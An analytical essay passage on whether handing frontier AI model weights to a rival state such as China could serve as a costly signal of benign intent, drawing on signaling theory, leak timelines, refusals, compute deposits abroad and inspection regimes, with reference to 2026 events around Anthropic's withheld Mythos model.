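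Handing over model weights would raise several of these doubts at once. The rival would expect the weights to leak anyway and discount the gift, its hawks would suspect a trick, and its officials would look at what else the sharer was doing. Of these, the sharer has the most control over its other conduct. If Washington gave Beijing a frontier model while blocking the chips needed to run it at scale, a Chinese leader could repeat Gorbachev's point about dairy machinery almost word for word.

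## Can a handover that reveals nothing still reassure?

A Chinese leader who dismissed an American handover as a trick would still have the model. His engineers could use it to find and repair weak points in China's power grid, and the repairs would protect China whatever Washington's motive.

A rival worries about whether the leading state wants to dominate it and whether that state could. A costly signal helps with the first worry, while a shared capability may help with the second. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly distinguishes two assurances that states might want about AI. One is that the balance of power among major states will stay much as it is. The other is that a state's AI work won't threaten other states' sovereignty, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents, even if the balance shifts. A handover mostly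 offers the assurance about the balance of power.

### Being safe without trusting

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader seeks hegemony. Suppose also that a hegemony-seeking state with sole use of the model has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding a way to dominate. The rival's risk of being dominated is then half the chance that such a state finds a way before its lead ends.

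| Exclusive months ($L$) | Chance that a hegemony-seeking state succeeds | Danger to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 71% | 35% |
| 6 | 26% | 13% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% |

If the rival can use the model at once, a handover on the first day removes this danger. In the basic model, both kinds of state share when the lead is two months, so the rival would still put the chance that the sharer is benign at 50 per cent, but it would be safer. A leak would have ended the danger after two months anyway, so the handover adds only two months of protection. A short lead therefore limits both how much a handover can protect the rival and how much it can reveal about the sharer.

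The handover is worth a little more than this if the date of the leak is uncertain. In the earlier example of steady theft, the model had a 5 per cent chance of staying exclusive for a whole year, and a cautious rival may care a lot about that chance. A handover also lets both governments know that the monopoly is over. An aggressor that doesn't know its model has been stolen might attack, wrongly believing that its rival has nothing comparable.

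In the book by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that equal hacking abilities might slightly favour peace, because a government that can't tell whether an enemy has broken into its military systems is less confident that a complicated operation will work. If he is right, equal abilities make the rival somewhat safer even if the model doesn't give it a reliable defence.

A handover that protects the rival usually also reveals something about the sharer's intentions, though, because an aggressor is least willing to share a lead that it thinks could be decisive. A handover can protect the rival without revealing anything only if an aggressor would also have a reason to give up a lead it could have used. For example, it might expect the rival to attack otherwise.

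### Four costs and a guarantee

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They use Quek's classification of costly signals, which sorts them by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. They add foreclosure guarantees, which make domination very difficult or impossible. In the table, the hospital examples are invented and the other three follow proposals in their paper.

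| Measure | When the state pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on free AI services for foreign hospitals |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A binding contract to fund those services for ten years |
| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | A public vow never to use AI against another state's sovereignty |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its word | AI chips held in a foreign country that can seize them after an attack |
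| Foreclosure guarantee | It gives up the option of dominating | AI systems that cannot help with a surprise attack |

In Quek's experiments, sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a signal more believable than a free one only when they were large. Reducible costs helped even when they were small. Quek's main examples are threats, so the results may not apply to gifts, but they are discouraging for a state that hopes to win trust with a small sacrifice.

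A decisive advantage makes all these signals harder to send. A loss may matter much less to a state once AI has made it stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Forfeiting $100 billion worth of chips would hurt the United States today, but might hardly matter if AI had multiplied its economy. Breaking promises might also do the state less harm. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and foreign governments would have less power to punish a state that no longer needed them.

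The type shift problem is that a benign state may not stay benign. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that it becomes aggressive before it gains the advantage. If war costs the rival $c$ and domination costs it $V$, the rival prefers to attack when

$$pV > c.$$

If domination is ten times as bad for the rival as war, it will attack a state it knows to be benign today when it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the state will turn hostile. A handover has an advantage over a promise because a new president can abandon a predecessor's promise but can't recall weights that Beijing has already copied.

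Their argument against sunk costs is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the rival will attack unless it sees a signal, and war would leave the leader 30 worse off. Domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. Signaling lets the aggressive leader avoid the loss of 30 and gain 100, so it will accept a sunk cost of up to 130. The restrained leader only avoids the loss, so it will accept at most 30. Any sunk cost high enough to stop the aggressive leader would therefore stop the restrained one too.

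### Where a handover fits

Patell and Guest do not classify handovers, so placing one in their scheme extends their work. They treat preserving a balance of AI capabilities as a separate strategy and set it aside, because their subject is a state that has a decisive advantage and chooses not to exploit it. However, they acknowledge that the line between lacking such an advantage and declining to use it is partly a matter of definition.

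A handover is partly a sunk cost, because the sharer gives up the months when it alone would have had the capability, whatever it does afterwards. If a handover were only a sunk cost, their argument would apply, and a rival couldn't use it to tell the two kinds of leader apart.

But a handover also takes away some of the means of domination. In the example, suppose that handing over everything promptly eliminates the prize of 100. The aggressive leader still shares, because losing the prize is better than losing it and also fighting a war that costs 30. The restrained leader also shares to avoid the war. The rival learns nothing about which leader it faces, but it no longer has a reason to attack either one.

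Patell and Guest find a similar result for tied hands. If a state would lose at least as much by breaking a promise as it would gain from domination, both kinds of state make the promise and keep it. The rival can then safely hold back without knowing which kind it faces.

A handover gives much weaker protection than a full foreclosure guarantee, because it covers only one model and the sharer's next model could make domination possible again. Foreclosure guarantees have a similar weakness, since an AI system that can't help with domination might help build a successor that can.

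A leak also changes this argument. If a rival knew that a leak would remove the prize within weeks, it would have little reason to attack even without the gift. It would need the gift only if it feared that the leak would come too late.

### What would a refusal reveal?

In the example, the aggressive leader shares only because it expects an attack if it refuses. But if both kinds of leader always share, the rival never sees a refusal and can't learn from experience which kind would refuse. Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because it gives zero divided by zero. The rival's response to an unexpected refusal therefore depends on which kind of leader it happens to believe would refuse.

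A small change in that belief can greatly change what a rival should infer from a refusal. Suppose 1 per cent of benign states refuse to share, perhaps because they are worried about safety, and 4 per cent of hegemony-seeking states refuse because they have a secret plan. A rival that initially gave a state a 50 per cent chance of being benign should lower that to 20 per cent if the state refuses. If the two rates were reversed, the rival should raise it to 80 per cent. With the original rates, sharing would raise it only to 51 per cent, so a refusal can be strong evidence even when a handover provides almost none.

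One way to choose the rival's belief after a refusal is to ask which kind of state has more reason to refuse. In the basic model with a two-month lead, sharing lowers the benign state's payoff by 2 and the hegemony-seeking state's by 8, and calm is worth 12 to each. The hegemony-seeking state gains by refusing if it expects to lose less than two-thirds of that calm, while the benign state gains only if it expects to lose less than a sixth (about 17 per cent), so a refusal looks hostile. But if calm were worth 60 to the hegemony-seeking state, it would refuse only if it expected to lose less than about 13 per cent of the calm. The benign state would then be slightly more willing to refuse, and a refusal would be weak evidence that the state is benign.

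An aggressor also gains little by withholding a capability that is about to leak. A rival should worry about a refusal to share mainly if it thinks the aggressor could do something important in the weeks before the leak.

Anthropic refused a request of this kind in 2026. In April it announced Mythos Preview but did not release it publicly, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. According to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, a representative of a Chinese think tank then urged the company to give Beijing access at a meeting in Singapore. The request did not officially come from the Chinese government, but it alarmed White House officials, some of whom saw it as a sign that Beijing would try every possible route to the model.

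Withholding the model did not make every Chinese observer suspicious. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes early coverage in the Chinese technology press as not particularly cynical, and one outlet published a defence of Anthropic's decision. But by August, China privately feared this one American model that it could not access, according to Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These reactions are compatible, because someone can accept an innocent reason for withholding a model and still fear what its owner could do with it.

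Governments can also have innocent reasons for restricting access. In June the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). DW cites a New York Times report that the order could stop even Anthropic's employees in Britain and Canada from using the models. Because the order also affected allies, Beijing had less reason to think it was aimed at China. Two weeks later, however, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some approved organisations, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Such selective access is harder to distinguish from favouring one's friends.

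A benign government might also lack the legal power to make a private company give up its model, or fear that terrorists would steal it from the rival's laboratories. An aggressor could give the same excuses. Beijing has also seen Anthropic argue publicly for staying ahead of China, which is a less innocent reason to withhold a model.

A leader could make an innocent refusal more believable by announcing in advance when it would withhold a model and applying the same rule to its allies.

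### Could the gift make an attack easier?

A handover that gives a rival less reason to attack may also give it better means of attacking. Mueller raises this worry about sharing technology in the book by Kreps and colleagues. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were dominated and sees a 20 per cent chance of that, so its expected loss is 20. It won't launch an attack that would prevent this but bring an expected loss of 30. A handover halves the danger, so the expected loss from domination falls to 10. But if the shared model also lets the rival attack by sabotaging the sharer's data centres, with an expected loss of 5, the rival now prefers to attack, although it is less afraid than before.

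Mueller is particularly worried about attacks that take few resources or are hard to trace. Good defences may not deter an attacker that loses little by failing, and threats of retaliation may not deter one that expects to stay hidden. A model that is good at hacking could make both problems worse.

If the rival would soon get the same model through a leak, a handover only brings this danger forward. In the months before the leak, the gift then makes the rival both safer and better armed. The sharer could delay the handover and use some of its exclusive time to prepare, but the handover would then be less informative. Mueller favours measures such as backup facilities and better ways to trace attacks, because these protect a state without threatening others.

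*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes another option, in which the sharer's model would run on special hardware held by the rival. The rival could use the model privately, and the sharer couldn't change its mind later and cut off access, but the rival couldn't look inside the model or get its weights. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the hardware could still take several years to develop.

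A leading state can also make itself less frightening without giving anything away. Mueller advises such a state to avoid exaggerating AI's military power when its rival feels insecure. He admits that the US government has little influence on this discussion compared with companies, which have a strong incentive to exaggerate that power to investors.

### What would stay costly despite leaks?

A promise to share future models is still a costly signal because it covers leads that today's leaks haven't eroded. The promise is an instalment cost by Quek's definitions, and one the sender may never bear in full. He notes that such a signal may need a separate arrangement to tie the sender's hands.

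American policy in 2026 shows how hard it would be to make this promise believable. The June order cut off foreign users with little warning. DW also describes an executive order, signed the same month, that required up to a month of federal vetting before the most advanced systems were released to the public. A promise to hand over every model on the day developers finish it would be hard to reconcile with such vetting, unless the government exempted its main rival from a rule that applied to its own citizens.

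Patell and Guest's main example of a reducible cost is placing computing power abroad. The United States would keep many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked its rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. A leaked model would not make the chips less valuable, because model weights can't replace them.

A state that kept its word would lose fairly little, though it would run some risk that the host seized the chips without good reason or copied the models running on them. An aggressor would expect to lose the chips just when it needed them. Yoder's complaint that most reassuring acts also hurt honest states therefore applies less to this one.

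The deposit would have to be worth at least as much as domination to deter every aggressor. A state with enough chips at home might not care about losing the rest, and a state with a decisive advantage might take them back by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike two targets at once. They think Washington would be very unlikely to agree to this today. Mueller adds that making the American AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure a rival would be difficult because the industry is so large and so much of it is private.

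Leaks could make such a deposit more effective. Patell and Guest observe that restraint may not have to last forever if rivals expect to catch up. If the rival would have an equivalent model within eight months, the deposit may only need to deter an attack until then. A short lead makes giving the model away uninformative, but it would also make this arrangement easier to sustain, at least until the next model.

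The sharer would lose some secrecy by letting inspectors in. They could discover how its military uses AI, learn training methods that would otherwise have stayed secret for longer, and reveal any better model it had kept back. Even if the rival had already obtained the sharer's best public model through a leak, it would still want to know whether a better one existed.

Patell and Guest explain that a rival would have to verify both that the systems it knows about can't or won't help with domination, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. The first is difficult because safeguards are easy to remove, so inspectors who approved a model in March would need a way to know that nobody had changed it by April. The second might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

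Vaynman and Volpe, in the book by Kreps and colleagues, argue that inspections are especially intrusive for AI because its civilian and military uses are closely integrated. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as separate hardware for military systems, that would make military uses visibly different from civilian ones. Inspectors might then need to see fewer unrelated secrets, but they would still have to look for military work on civilian machines.

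Neither country has gone nearly this far. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories with continuing access to training. In *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, published in The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao points out that Amodei's proposal is not US regulation. China's regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but its rules don't give outside evaluators a continuing role during development. Letting in evaluators from a rival state would be a much bigger step.

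The two governments have started with an incident channel, but public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time. They note that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about dangerous capabilities, and that the main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million. Even a president who wanted to show Beijing every powerful American model might not have a complete list.
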